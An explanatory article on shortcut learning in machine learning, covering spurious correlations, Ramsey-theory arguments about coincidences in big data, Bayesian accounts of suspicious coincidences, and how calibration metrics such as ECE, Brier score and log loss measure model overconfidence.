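# Shortcut learning and overconfidence in models that lack structural abstraction

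## What shortcuts, structural abstraction and calibration are

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system gets its training examples right for reasons that have little to do with the task. It can score well on every test that resembles its training and then fail when conditions change, sometimes with high confidence in the wrong answer. Researchers have found cases in image recognition, medical diagnosis, language processing and hiring software. A common explanation is that these systems lack an abstract representation of the rule behind the examples, which would have carried over to new cases.

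### Training and the cow on the grass

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells photographs of cows from photographs of camels. She labels several thousand pictures and uses them to train a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. At first the network's answers are close to random. A training procedure measures the error on the labelled pictures, shifts the values slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this many times. This is called empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" means expected error, and it is "empirical" because the procedure estimates it from the examples. The procedure contains no description of a cow, so the network can come to rely on any property of the pictures that lowers the average error, such as the outline of a horn or the colour of the ground. Researchers call these properties features.

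Suppose most of the cows in the collection stand on pasture and most of the camels in desert. A network that labels green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel" will get most of the training pictures right but fail on a cow at the beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) presented this version of the example as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

The evidence behind the cow example is thinner than its fame suggests. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) printed three photographs of cows with the labels that a commercial image-tagging service gave them. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two beach pictures, "cow" was missing from the top five labels, though one of them was labelled "mammal" at 0.96. Later papers misdescribed this as a training experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk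 Minimization?* (2020), for instance, wrongly says that Beery and her co-authors trained a network to separate cows from camels.

Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which are triggered by an animal's warmth or movement, at 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the places and tested it on new pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine others. The classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06% of pictures from the familiar places and 41.04% from the unfamiliar ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not account for the gap. When they cropped each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate for unfamiliar places was still more than double the rate for familiar ones, so the background cannot be the only cause of the gap.

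An environment is a source or setting of data within which the correlations stay fixed, such as a single camera location or hospital. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it usually results from moving from one environment to another.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term "shortcut learning" its present sense in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which used it to group a range of known failures. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. Of all possible rules, only some work on the training data, fewer also work on new data from the same source, and fewer still work on systematically different data.

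Their demonstration uses a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category. The experimenters preferred the shape rule, but nothing in the training images made it a better fit than the other two.

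In a medical example of the same problem, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, using signs such as a metal token that staff placed in the picture. This helped it predict pneumonia in the training data because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

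*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines shortcuts formally. A task maps input features to a target, and the set of relevant features, *R*, contains those that bear on solving the task in the intended way. The correlation *c*(*f*, *t*) between an input feature *f* and the target *t* ranges from 0 to 1, and it is spurious whenever *f* is outside *R*, even if it equals 1. A shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Shortcuts are therefore a property of the model, which may in principle not use the spurious correlations in its data.

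Whether a feature is relevant or spurious depends on what the classifier is for. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The lake in the background is spurious if the aim is to sort the birds by their bodies, but if the aim is to sort them by habitat, the lake is relevant and the webbed feet are spurious.

A more recent definition does not depend on relevance. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part using only statistics. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that bright nights and large tides go together because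 the phase of the moon drives both. Statisticians call the correlation spurious because neither causes the other, yet a program that predicted tides from moonlight might keep doing fairly well. Anyone who thinks moonlight is irrelevant to tides will call that a shortcut under the 2024 definition. It is not a shortcut under the 2026 definition, because the correlation stays the same in deployment.

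Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. They describe three existing approaches, which treat a shortcut as a feature that fails under distribution shift, has no causal link to the label, or breaks under deliberate tampering. They instead define one feature as a shortcut relative to another, based on how a model errs on pairs of examples where the two features disagree. This definition is broad, and they prove that under it any classifier with accuracy above zero but below perfect has some shortcut relative to the true feature.

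A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change, because it does not use what defines the task. This definition is the most useful one for weighing explanations because it includes both the failure and the reason for it.

### Coincidences and unstable correlations

Spurious regularities come about in two ways, and much of the argument over shortcuts depends on keeping them apart.

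Suppose the developer has only forty photographs and, by luck, most of the cows in them face left. This is a coincidence, a pattern that chance produces in a finite sample, and it will disappear as more photographs arrive from the same farms. Farmers keep cows on grass, however, so ten thousand more photographs from those farms will only make the correlation between cows and grass look firmer. This is an unstable correlation, meaning a real association in the training source that persists with more data from that source but weakens or reverses elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine pictures from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one set and 90% in the other. More pictures from either country would leave its percentage unchanged, so the developer has to compare the two countries to see that the correlation varies.

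The two also require different tests. If the developer tests the network on a large new batch of photographs from the same farms, a rule based on facing left does little better than guessing, while the grass rule still works. Only photographs of cows in another environment will expose the grass rule. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definitions, the left-facing rule is overfitting and the grass rule is a shortcut.

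Other authors are less strict. Bell and Wang analysed 65 works on the subject and found that some call a correlation spurious when it fails on an ordinary test set, while others call it spurious unless it holds in entirely new settings. Steinmann and colleagues separate "world-induced" correlations, such as waterbirds near water, from "sampling-induced" ones, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Both kinds are unstable correlations, though the term "sampling-induced" can wrongly suggest chance. Their framework explicitly assumes that no errors arise in drawing the sample from its source, so more pictures collected in the same way would carry the same signature.

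More data therefore removes coincidental correlations but does not, by itself, remove the one between cows and grass. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts were not disappearing as datasets grew by orders of magnitude. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) found evidence that larger models do not reliably help either. They tested 194 publicly available models that match images to text. One of their tests uses composite pictures of city cars and country cars, each against a city or country background and beside a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The score is a model's accuracy on the combination it handles worst. Model size correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but at 0.05 with this worst-case score, which is statistically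 indistinguishable from zero.

The size of the training set was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41. Careful selection of the data also mattered a good deal. At around two billion pictures, models trained on a curated collection averaged 78.7% on the worst combination, against 54.1% for an unfiltered web crawl. More data may help with an unstable correlation because a larger crawl draws on more varied sources, but the 0.41 figure alone cannot confirm this. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems.

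### Structural abstraction

To use the underlying rule instead of a shortcut, a learner has to represent that rule in some form. Structural abstraction means representing the rule or relations that generate the data separately from the data's surface content, so that the learner can apply them to new content.

Two learners can give identical answers to single-digit sums using different methods. One has memorized the answers to all the sums it has met, including all hundred pairs of single digits. The other adds the columns from the right and carries. Only the second can work out 68 plus 57, because the first has no stored answer for it.

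Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, describe abstraction as replacing particular values with variables, which takes a learner from "3 and 4 make 7" to a function of any *x* and *y*. They borrow the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that right answers alone never settle which function a learner has. If a learner has only done sums with numbers below 57, its answers fit addition and "quus" equally well. Quus is an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. The problem also arises in practice. Barman and colleagues report that models with nearly perfect scores on numbers of the length they had trained on collapse on longer ones, although the rule for adding does not change with length.

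For cows, the counterpart of the rule is less clear-cut. It would be some representation of the animal's parts and their arrangement that stays the same whatever the background.

Neither "structural abstraction" nor "abstraction" has an agreed formal definition. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026) notes that a definition that works in one context may fail in another, and uses a schema of entities and the relations among them. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) describes abstraction as what allows an agent to recognise the same structure in two situations that look different. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses extending a concept to new situations, as people do when they go from a bridge over a river to a bridge across the gender gap.

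Mitchell also reviews the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, in which an analogy matches relations in preference to surface attributes. For example, planets circle the sun as electrons circle the nucleus, though planets and electrons don't look alike. Mitchell objects that real situations do not come already divided into objects, attributes and relations. A bridge, for example, could be any of the three. The objection also applies to structural abstraction, because what counts as surface or structure depends partly on how someone describes the case.

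Structural abstraction is a matter of degree. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small model that solved single-digit sums it had never seen, which no table of stored answers could do, but scored 0% on addition when the numbers ranged from 0 to 19. It had learned more than stored answers but much less than the general rule for addition. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models memorized wrong answers in their training data, yet the researchers could still read the correct ones from the models' internal activity, so the models held both the rule and the stored answers. Saying that a model "lacks structural abstraction" therefore means that it has little of it for a particular task.

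### Confidence and calibration

Many models attach a number, called the model's confidence, to each answer, such as the tagging service's 0.99 for the cow on the pasture. A language model can also express confidence in words, such as "I'm 90% sure." A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

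Both properties depend on the data as well as the model. Suppose the cow classifier gives each of a hundred pasture pictures a confidence of 95% and gets 95 right. It is well calibrated on those pictures. If the same classifier gives each of a hundred beach pictures a confidence of 95% but gets 60 right, it is overconfident on the beach pictures.

A model can rely on a shortcut without being overconfident. The tagging service gave the beach pictures labels that fitted the scene, such as "water" and "beach", but left out the cow. Geirhos and colleagues describe a clearer case of confident error, in which networks label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty.

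Four views of the problem compete, and three of them concern compression, which means using regularities in data to restate the data in fewer bits. The first is that the learner compresses too little and stores many separate surface patterns where a single rule would describe the same data more briefly. The second is that the learner compresses correctly but has too little data, so the shortcut is the shortest description of the examples it had. The third is that compressing one body of data, however thoroughly, cannot show which of its regularities will hold elsewhere. The fourth treats overconfidence as a separate problem, caused by how developers train models and by the rules for scoring their answers on tests.

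## Why rich data contain coincidences that look like rules

The cows in the developer's forty photographs faced left by chance, which is more likely in a small collection. Photographs have many other properties, from the height of the horizon to the brightness of a single pixel, and any of them might also have matched the labels by chance. The number of such coincidences depends on how many properties there are and how many examples they have to match.

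### Counting the features that fit by chance

Suppose each photograph has *d* features, and a separate coin toss decides whether each one is present, so none of them is related to cows. A given feature agrees with the label of one photograph with probability 1/2, and with the labels of all *m* photographs with probability 1/2ᵐ. The expected number of features that fit every label is therefore *d*/2ᵐ. With a million features and 20 photographs, this number is 0.95, and the chance that at least one feature fits every label is about 61%. With 40 photographs, the chance is about one in a million.

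Each extra photograph halves the expected number of features that match the labels by chance, so doubling the number of features can be offset by adding just one photograph. With 30 photographs and a billion features, the expected number is about the same as with 20 photographs and a million features. On these figures, a single feature should rarely match the labels perfectly by chance in any reasonably large dataset.

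That protection is weaker than it looks, because a large dataset may contain few examples that bear on a particular distinction. A collection of a million bird photographs might include only 20 of two rare gull species combined, so *m* is 20 for telling them apart. Learners also tolerate some errors. If a feature may disagree with up to two of the 20 labels, the expected number of chance fits rises from 0.95 to about 200.

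Combining features increases the number of chance fits much more. A learner might use the rule "cow if exactly one of these two features is present", or "cow if an odd number of these three are present". Each rule also agrees with a label half the time by chance, and a million features form an enormous number of pairs and triples. The table gives the expected number of rules that fit every label by chance.

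| Features in the rule | Possible rules | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 million | 0.95 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| Two | 500 billion | 480,000 | 0.45 | under 0.000001 |
| Three | 167 quadrillion | 160 billion | 150,000 | 0.14 |

A neural network adds up many features, each with an adjustable weight. With forty features, some choice of weights will reproduce any labels on forty photographs, provided that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. A perfect score on the training data is then no evidence that the network has found a rule.

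More photographs from the same source still expose rules of this kind. A chance rule is as likely to be wrong as right about each new photograph, so of the 150,000 three-feature rules that fit 40 photographs, only about 150 would still fit after ten more. Real features are not independent coin tosses, though. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so a million pixels offer far fewer than a million independent chances of a match. The table therefore shows how fast coincidences multiply, but it is a poor estimate of how many a real dataset holds.

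Statisticians call this problem multiple testing. If an analyst tests a million useless features at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50,000 will pass. *Caveat emptor* (2019), a review of the risks of using big data for human development, warns that significance tests don't protect against this sort of dredging. It also says that the number of potential false findings grows exponentially as data get larger. The calculation above supports that only when the data grow by gaining features. More features, and especially combinations of features, create more candidates for a chance match, whereas more examples eliminate them.

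### Patterns that no large database can avoid

This seems to contradict a well-known mathematical argument that more data always brings more meaningless patterns. Calude and Longo (2016) made the argument in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, against a 2008 *Wired* essay in which Chris Anderson claimed that science could manage without theories if it had enough data. They draw on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure must be before some pattern has to appear in it.

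The simplest case concerns strings of 0s and 1s. In the string 01100110, no three equal digits are evenly spaced. Adding a 0 to the end puts 0s at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 instead puts 1s at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 possible strings of nine 0s and 1s contain three evenly spaced equal digits. Van der Waerden's theorem generalises the result: for any number of symbols and any *k*, every string beyond a certain length contains *k* evenly spaced copies of the same symbol.

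Ramsey's theorem is a similar result for relations. Among any six people, either three all know one another or three are all strangers. Any one of the six either knows at least three of the others or is a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or the three are mutual strangers. The same argument works in reverse if she is a stranger to three. The general theorem extends this from pairs to combinations of any fixed size, and from two classes to any finite number. However the combinations are sorted into classes, a large enough set always contains a group of the desired size in which every combination belongs to the same class.

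A sufficiently large database must therefore contain such patterns even if coin tosses produced every entry. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and argue that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious in this sense. Their argument relies on the fact that there are far fewer short strings than long ones, so only a tiny fraction of long strings can be compressed into a much shorter description. For example, fewer than one in 10⁸² of all strings of 2,048 digits can be shortened by 13.6%. Nearly all long strings are thus random, in the sense that no program can describe them much more briefly than by listing their digits.

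This last step is the weak one, because the calculation covers all possible strings, and real databases are not chosen from them at random. The 13.6% figure was the best average saving in a benchmark of file-compression formats. Ordinary files can therefore routinely be compressed by an amount that is impossible for almost all strings, which makes them very far from typical. The calculation doesn't estimate how many correlations in hospital records or photographs are accidental.

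The theorems show that the presence of a pattern alone is not evidence of a law, since every large dataset contains one. *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds* (2018) points out that these patterns are not properties of a particular sequence, because every sequence has them. They are also of little use for prediction. For example, finding 0s at positions 1, 5 and 9 does not help predict the value at position 13.

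The theorems of Ramsey theory guarantee only that a pattern exists somewhere in the data, among items that the searcher picks out afterwards. A classifier's rule, by contrast, has to fit all the labels, or nearly all. As a database grows, it will contain longer accidental patterns, but any rule fixed in advance becomes less likely to fit by luck. Ramsey theory is therefore consistent with the claim that more examples remove coincidences.

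The guaranteed patterns are also small relative to the amount of data they require. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), an informal restatement of the argument, concedes that the required size is "huge". Even the conjectured upper limit on the length needed to guarantee ten equal digits at equal distances is 2¹⁰⁰ digits, about 10³⁰. These limitations do not undermine Calude and Longo's more modest conclusion that data mining is a useful scientific tool but should not replace hypotheses and experiments.

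An unavoidable pattern can also serve as a baseline. Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, join every pair of items in a dataset with a red line if the two are related and a blue one if they are not. Goodman's 1959 theorem shows that at least about a quarter of the triangles in a large dataset must have three sides of one colour. Pawliuk and Waddell applied this to the records of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 votes, counting two members as related if they differed on no more than a chosen number of votes. The share of single-colour triangles was 59% with a cut-off of five votes and 27.1% with a cut-off of nine, barely above the unavoidable minimum of 24.8%.

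Pawliuk and Waddell describe any excess over the guaranteed minimum as potentially meaningful, but an imbalance of colours alone can produce an excess. If 80% of the lines are red by chance, 52% of the triangles will have three sides of the same colour. Pawliuk and Waddell also calculate what random colouring would produce, but they consider the guaranteed minimum a better standard for their purposes. Random data with the same share of red lines would be a fairer comparison for separating structure from luck.

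### How a learner can weigh a coincidence

A learner that only checks whether rules fit the examples cannot choose among those that do. A learner that works with explicit hypotheses can also calculate how probable the examples would be under each one. The standard illustration is the number game, which Tenenbaum (2000) used in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* to study how people generalise. A computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees a few accepted numbers, drawn at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

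Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. They fit both "powers of two", which covers seven numbers up to 100, and "even numbers", which covers 50. If the rule is "even numbers", each number had a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn, so the probability of these four draws is 1 in 50⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. If the rule is "powers of two", the probability is 1 in 7⁴, or 1 in 2,401. The odds therefore favor "powers of two" by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1. Under what Tenenbaum calls the size principle, the smaller of two hypotheses that fit has the advantage, and that advantage multiplies with every example. Here it was about 7 to 1 after the first number and 51 to 1 after the second.

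By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, which are the odds it gave the two hypotheses beforehand. A player who had thought "even numbers" a hundred times more likely would still prefer "powers of two" by 26 to 1.

The eight people in Tenenbaum's experiment behaved much like this. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 and 17 a little higher. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which no simple rule picks out, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples.

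His model reproduces all three patterns because it averages the predictions of every hypothesis, weighted by its probability. When plausible hypotheses disagree about a number, the model's confidence in that number stays moderate. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 47% for a variant that used only the smallest rule that fitted the examples. That variant was certain of every answer after a single example. Similarly, if three features fit a classifier's training labels and it relies on only one, it will be overconfident about new cases where the features disagree.

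The size principle favours the smallest hypothesis that covers the examples, whether or not it is the true rule. For the four examples here, that hypothesis is the list 2, 8, 16, 64 itself, whose likelihood is (7/4)⁴, or about 9, times that of "powers of two". Tenenbaum's model avoids rote learning only because its 5,083 hypotheses don't include such lists. They consist of familiar mathematical properties and runs of consecutive numbers. A learner that considered every possible set of numbers would have to give arbitrary lists a low prior probability to avoid it.

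The size principle also assumes that someone drew the examples from the concept itself. If someone instead picks numbers from the whole range and then labels them, every rule that fits the labels makes them equally certain, so smaller rules gain no advantage. The developer's labelled photographs of cows and camels are closer to this second case, so the principle would give her network little help.

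### Evidence for a cause, or a drop in complexity

In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the currently favoured theory of what causes what, though not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability. Low probability cannot be what makes an event a coincidence, because ten heads in a row have the same probability, 1 in 1,024, as any other sequence of ten coin tosses.

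Suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads. Five heads in a row are 32 times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, but the odds still favour a fair coin by about 31 to 1, so the run is probably a coincidence. After ten heads the odds are roughly even. After 15 they favour the two-headed coin by about 33 to 1, which is strong enough to treat the run as evidence rather than coincidence.

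The same calculation applies to the million features. If exactly one of them is the true rule, the prior odds against any particular feature being it are about a million to one. Matching 20 labels multiplies a feature's odds by 2²⁰, also about a million, so a feature that fits all 20 is about as likely to be a coincidence as the rule. After 40 matching labels, the odds are about a million to one that it is the rule.

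Griffiths and Tenenbaum studied why coincidences lead to both discoveries and superstition. In 1854 the London physician John Snow found that cholera victims clustered around a water pump in Broad Street, which strengthened his unpopular theory that water carried the disease. During the Second World War, Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. R. D. Clarke later tested this belief by dividing 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counting how many of the 537 bombs that fell there had landed in each. The counts matched what random scatter would produce. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude from their experiments that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately but go wrong by overestimating how plausible new causes are.

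Dessalles (2011), in *Coincidences and the Encounter Problem*, offers a rival account that starts from complexity. The complexity of an event is the length, in bits, of the shortest description available to the person concerned. He compares two descriptions. One gives the steps by which the world, as the person understands it, would produce the event, and the other only has to pick the event out. An event is unexpected to the extent that the second is shorter than the first:

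unexpectedness = complexity of producing the event − complexity of describing it

His example is a car's odometer that reads 66666. Producing this reading requires setting five separate digits, each of which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Describing it requires choosing only one digit and repeating it. Ignoring the bits for the instruction to repeat, which are the same on both sides, the drop is 4 × log₂ 10, or about 13.3 bits. A reading of 67426 is just as improbable, but it has no such short description and doesn't seem remarkable.

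A probability calculation gives the same answer. Ten of the 100,000 possible readings repeat a single digit, which is 1 in 10,000, and log₂ 10,000 is 13.3. For Griffiths and Tenenbaum, an event is striking only if it supports some alternative theory. Dessalles doesn't require one, which fits the odometer example, because the reading surprises people who have no doubts about how odometers work. His account also covers a chance meeting with a colleague in a small Guatemalan village. The place takes many bits to specify and the colleague very few, so the drop in complexity is large.

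Dessalles's account explains better than the Bayesian one why people notice some coincidences and overlook others. The Bayesian account is more useful for deciding whether to trust a pattern, because a large drop in complexity can have no implications for what comes next. An odometer reading of 66666 is unusually simple to describe, but the reading a kilometre later will still be 66667. The drop also depends on which descriptions a person has available, much as the size principle depends on the list of hypotheses. For instance, a feature that matches 20 labels does not shorten the description if naming it among a million features takes about 20 bits.

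### Language models in the number game

Both accounts assume that the learner has hypotheses to compare. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour the smaller hypothesis as people do. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 146 sets of one to four numbers, taken from an earlier study with 606 human participants. They also built a version with 181 sets of cities. For example, Frankfurt and Marseille fit both "European cities" and "cities in the northern hemisphere".

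For each set, they asked a model whether the program would produce other numbers or cities, and compared its yes and no answers with those each hypothesis implies. If a model is sensitive to coincidence, its answers should match the smallest hypothesis more closely as the set grows from one example to four.

When the researchers simply asked the question, they found no strong effect. Most models did no better than answering at random or always answering "yes". Llama 3 answered yes to 85% of the number questions, against 24% for people. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on questions about the properties of individual numbers, so it had the relevant knowledge but evidently did not use it unprompted.

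The researchers then supplied the candidate hypotheses by listing the properties of every item in the question, such as that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. With these lists, GPT-4o closely matched human behaviour on the numbers. The other models were less consistent. Llama 3 and Mistral showed a substantial effect for cities but a weaker one for numbers, and Gemma 2 showed no clear pattern. In a third condition, the prompt included two worked examples whose answers named a rule, such as "divisible by 3". GPT-4o did about as well with these examples as with the lists, while some of the weaker models still did no better than chance on numbers.

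The lists make the task easier but the result harder to interpret. A model could approximate the smallest hypothesis by accepting only numbers that share every property common to the examples, without accounting for how improbable the examples would be under a larger hypothesis. GPT-4o's success with the worked examples is more informative because it had to supply the properties of the new numbers itself, though the examples had shown it what kind of rule to look for.

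All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Many later models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is closer to the condition with worked examples than to the direct question. These later models may therefore not fail on direct questions as the five did.

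## How calibration is measured and how it can hide a shortcut

Users could in principle detect a shortcut from a model's confidence, if that confidence fell whenever the rules that fit the training data gave different predictions. Researchers judge whether a model's confidence is trustworthy by comparing it with the model's accuracy. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 metrics for this comparison. A model that relies entirely on a shortcut can get a perfect score on one of the most widely used metrics.

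### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p* that it gives,

probability that the answer is right, given confidence *p* = *p*

Calibration only makes sense for many answers together. A single answer given with confidence 0.7 is either right (1) or wrong (0), so its confidence is off by 0.3 or 0.7.

Models seldom give exactly the same confidence many times, so researchers sort answers into ranges of confidence called bins. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point for each bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

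Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the bins. The table shows the calculation for 200 made-up answers from the cow classifier.

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
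|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08. Average confidence is 0.82 and accuracy is 0.75, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.07. The ECE is slightly higher because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin, and that gap adds to the total instead of offsetting the others.

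A model can therefore have a poor ECE because it is too cautious. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested "decision models", language models that return a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. The largest, Clef-27B, chose the right level of urgency for all 150 invented emergency patients. Its ECE was still 0.091 because its average confidence was only about 0.91.

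Delaunay also found that the "confidence" these models return does not estimate the chance of being right. In four of the five models, it measures how concentrated the probabilities are. One answer had a probability of 0.896 but a "confidence" of 0.632. Delaunay measured calibration with the probability instead. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which number they use.

### Bins, small samples and base rates

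The choice of bins affects the score, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.82, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with confidence 0.88, all of them right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0, because overconfidence in the first set cancels underconfidence in the second. If the analyst splits that bin at 0.85, each half has a gap of 0.12, and the ECE is 0.12. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of binning.

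Narrower bins reduce the cancelling but leave fewer answers in each bin, so luck has more effect on the measured accuracy. Because the formula ignores the direction of a gap, good and bad luck both raise the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer with confidence 0.8, luck alone will produce an average gap of about 0.06 in a test of 25 answers and about 0.006 in a test of 2,500.

*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls this effect "folding" and warns that it distorts comparisons between groups of patients. In one comparison it cites, the smallest racial and ethnic group was less than a tenth the size of the largest, so a model could look worse calibrated for that group just because the group was small. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) found that a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than a mediocre one on small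 datasets.

These faults do not always change the conclusion. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) recalculated the ECE of models that detect clinical conditions, using between 5 and 50 bins. The overall score changed moderately, but with every number of bins the error was much higher when the condition was present than when it was absent.

A more basic fault of ECE, which no choice of bins can fix, is that it can rank a useless model above an excellent one. Suppose 70% of the pictures in a collection show cows, and a model answers "cow" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its ECE is 0, although it can't tell a cow from a camel. A second model that gets every picture right with confidence 0.95 has a worse ECE of 0.05.

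### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures avoid this mistake. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gave an outcome and the result, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better on both. Both are "proper" scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability.

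Suppose a model gives a set of answers with confidence *p*, and a fraction *q* of them are right. The Brier score for those answers is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when *p* equals *q*, and it is small only if the model's answers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The model that always answers "cow" with confidence 0.7 scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, while the model that is always right with confidence 0.95 scores 0.0025, so the Brier score correctly ranks the second model as better.

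Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total, and no answer can add more than 1. The same answer adds 4.6 to the log loss total, and at a confidence of 0.9999 it would add 9.2.

The base-rate fault also appears in real experiments. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for phrases in language models' written reasoning that go with high confidence, then told the models to avoid them. For a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, ECE improved from 0.245 to 0.079. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 62.0% to 25.1%, about what guessing would achieve with four options, and its confidence fell to match. Its Brier score, which here sums the squared differences over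 all the options and so can reach 2, worsened from 0.615 to 0.769. This was the most extreme result among the nine models, five of which became more accurate.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) describes a milder version. Step-by-step reasoning brought a model's confidence closer to its average accuracy but did not consistently help separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

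### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer errors. Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy the paper tested and often the most effective. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), however, found that language models are mostly well calibrated before developers train them to follow instructions.

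A network computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, *T*, before the conversion. With two possible answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.75. Developers choose *T* using labelled examples kept out of training, usually by picking the value with the lowest log loss.

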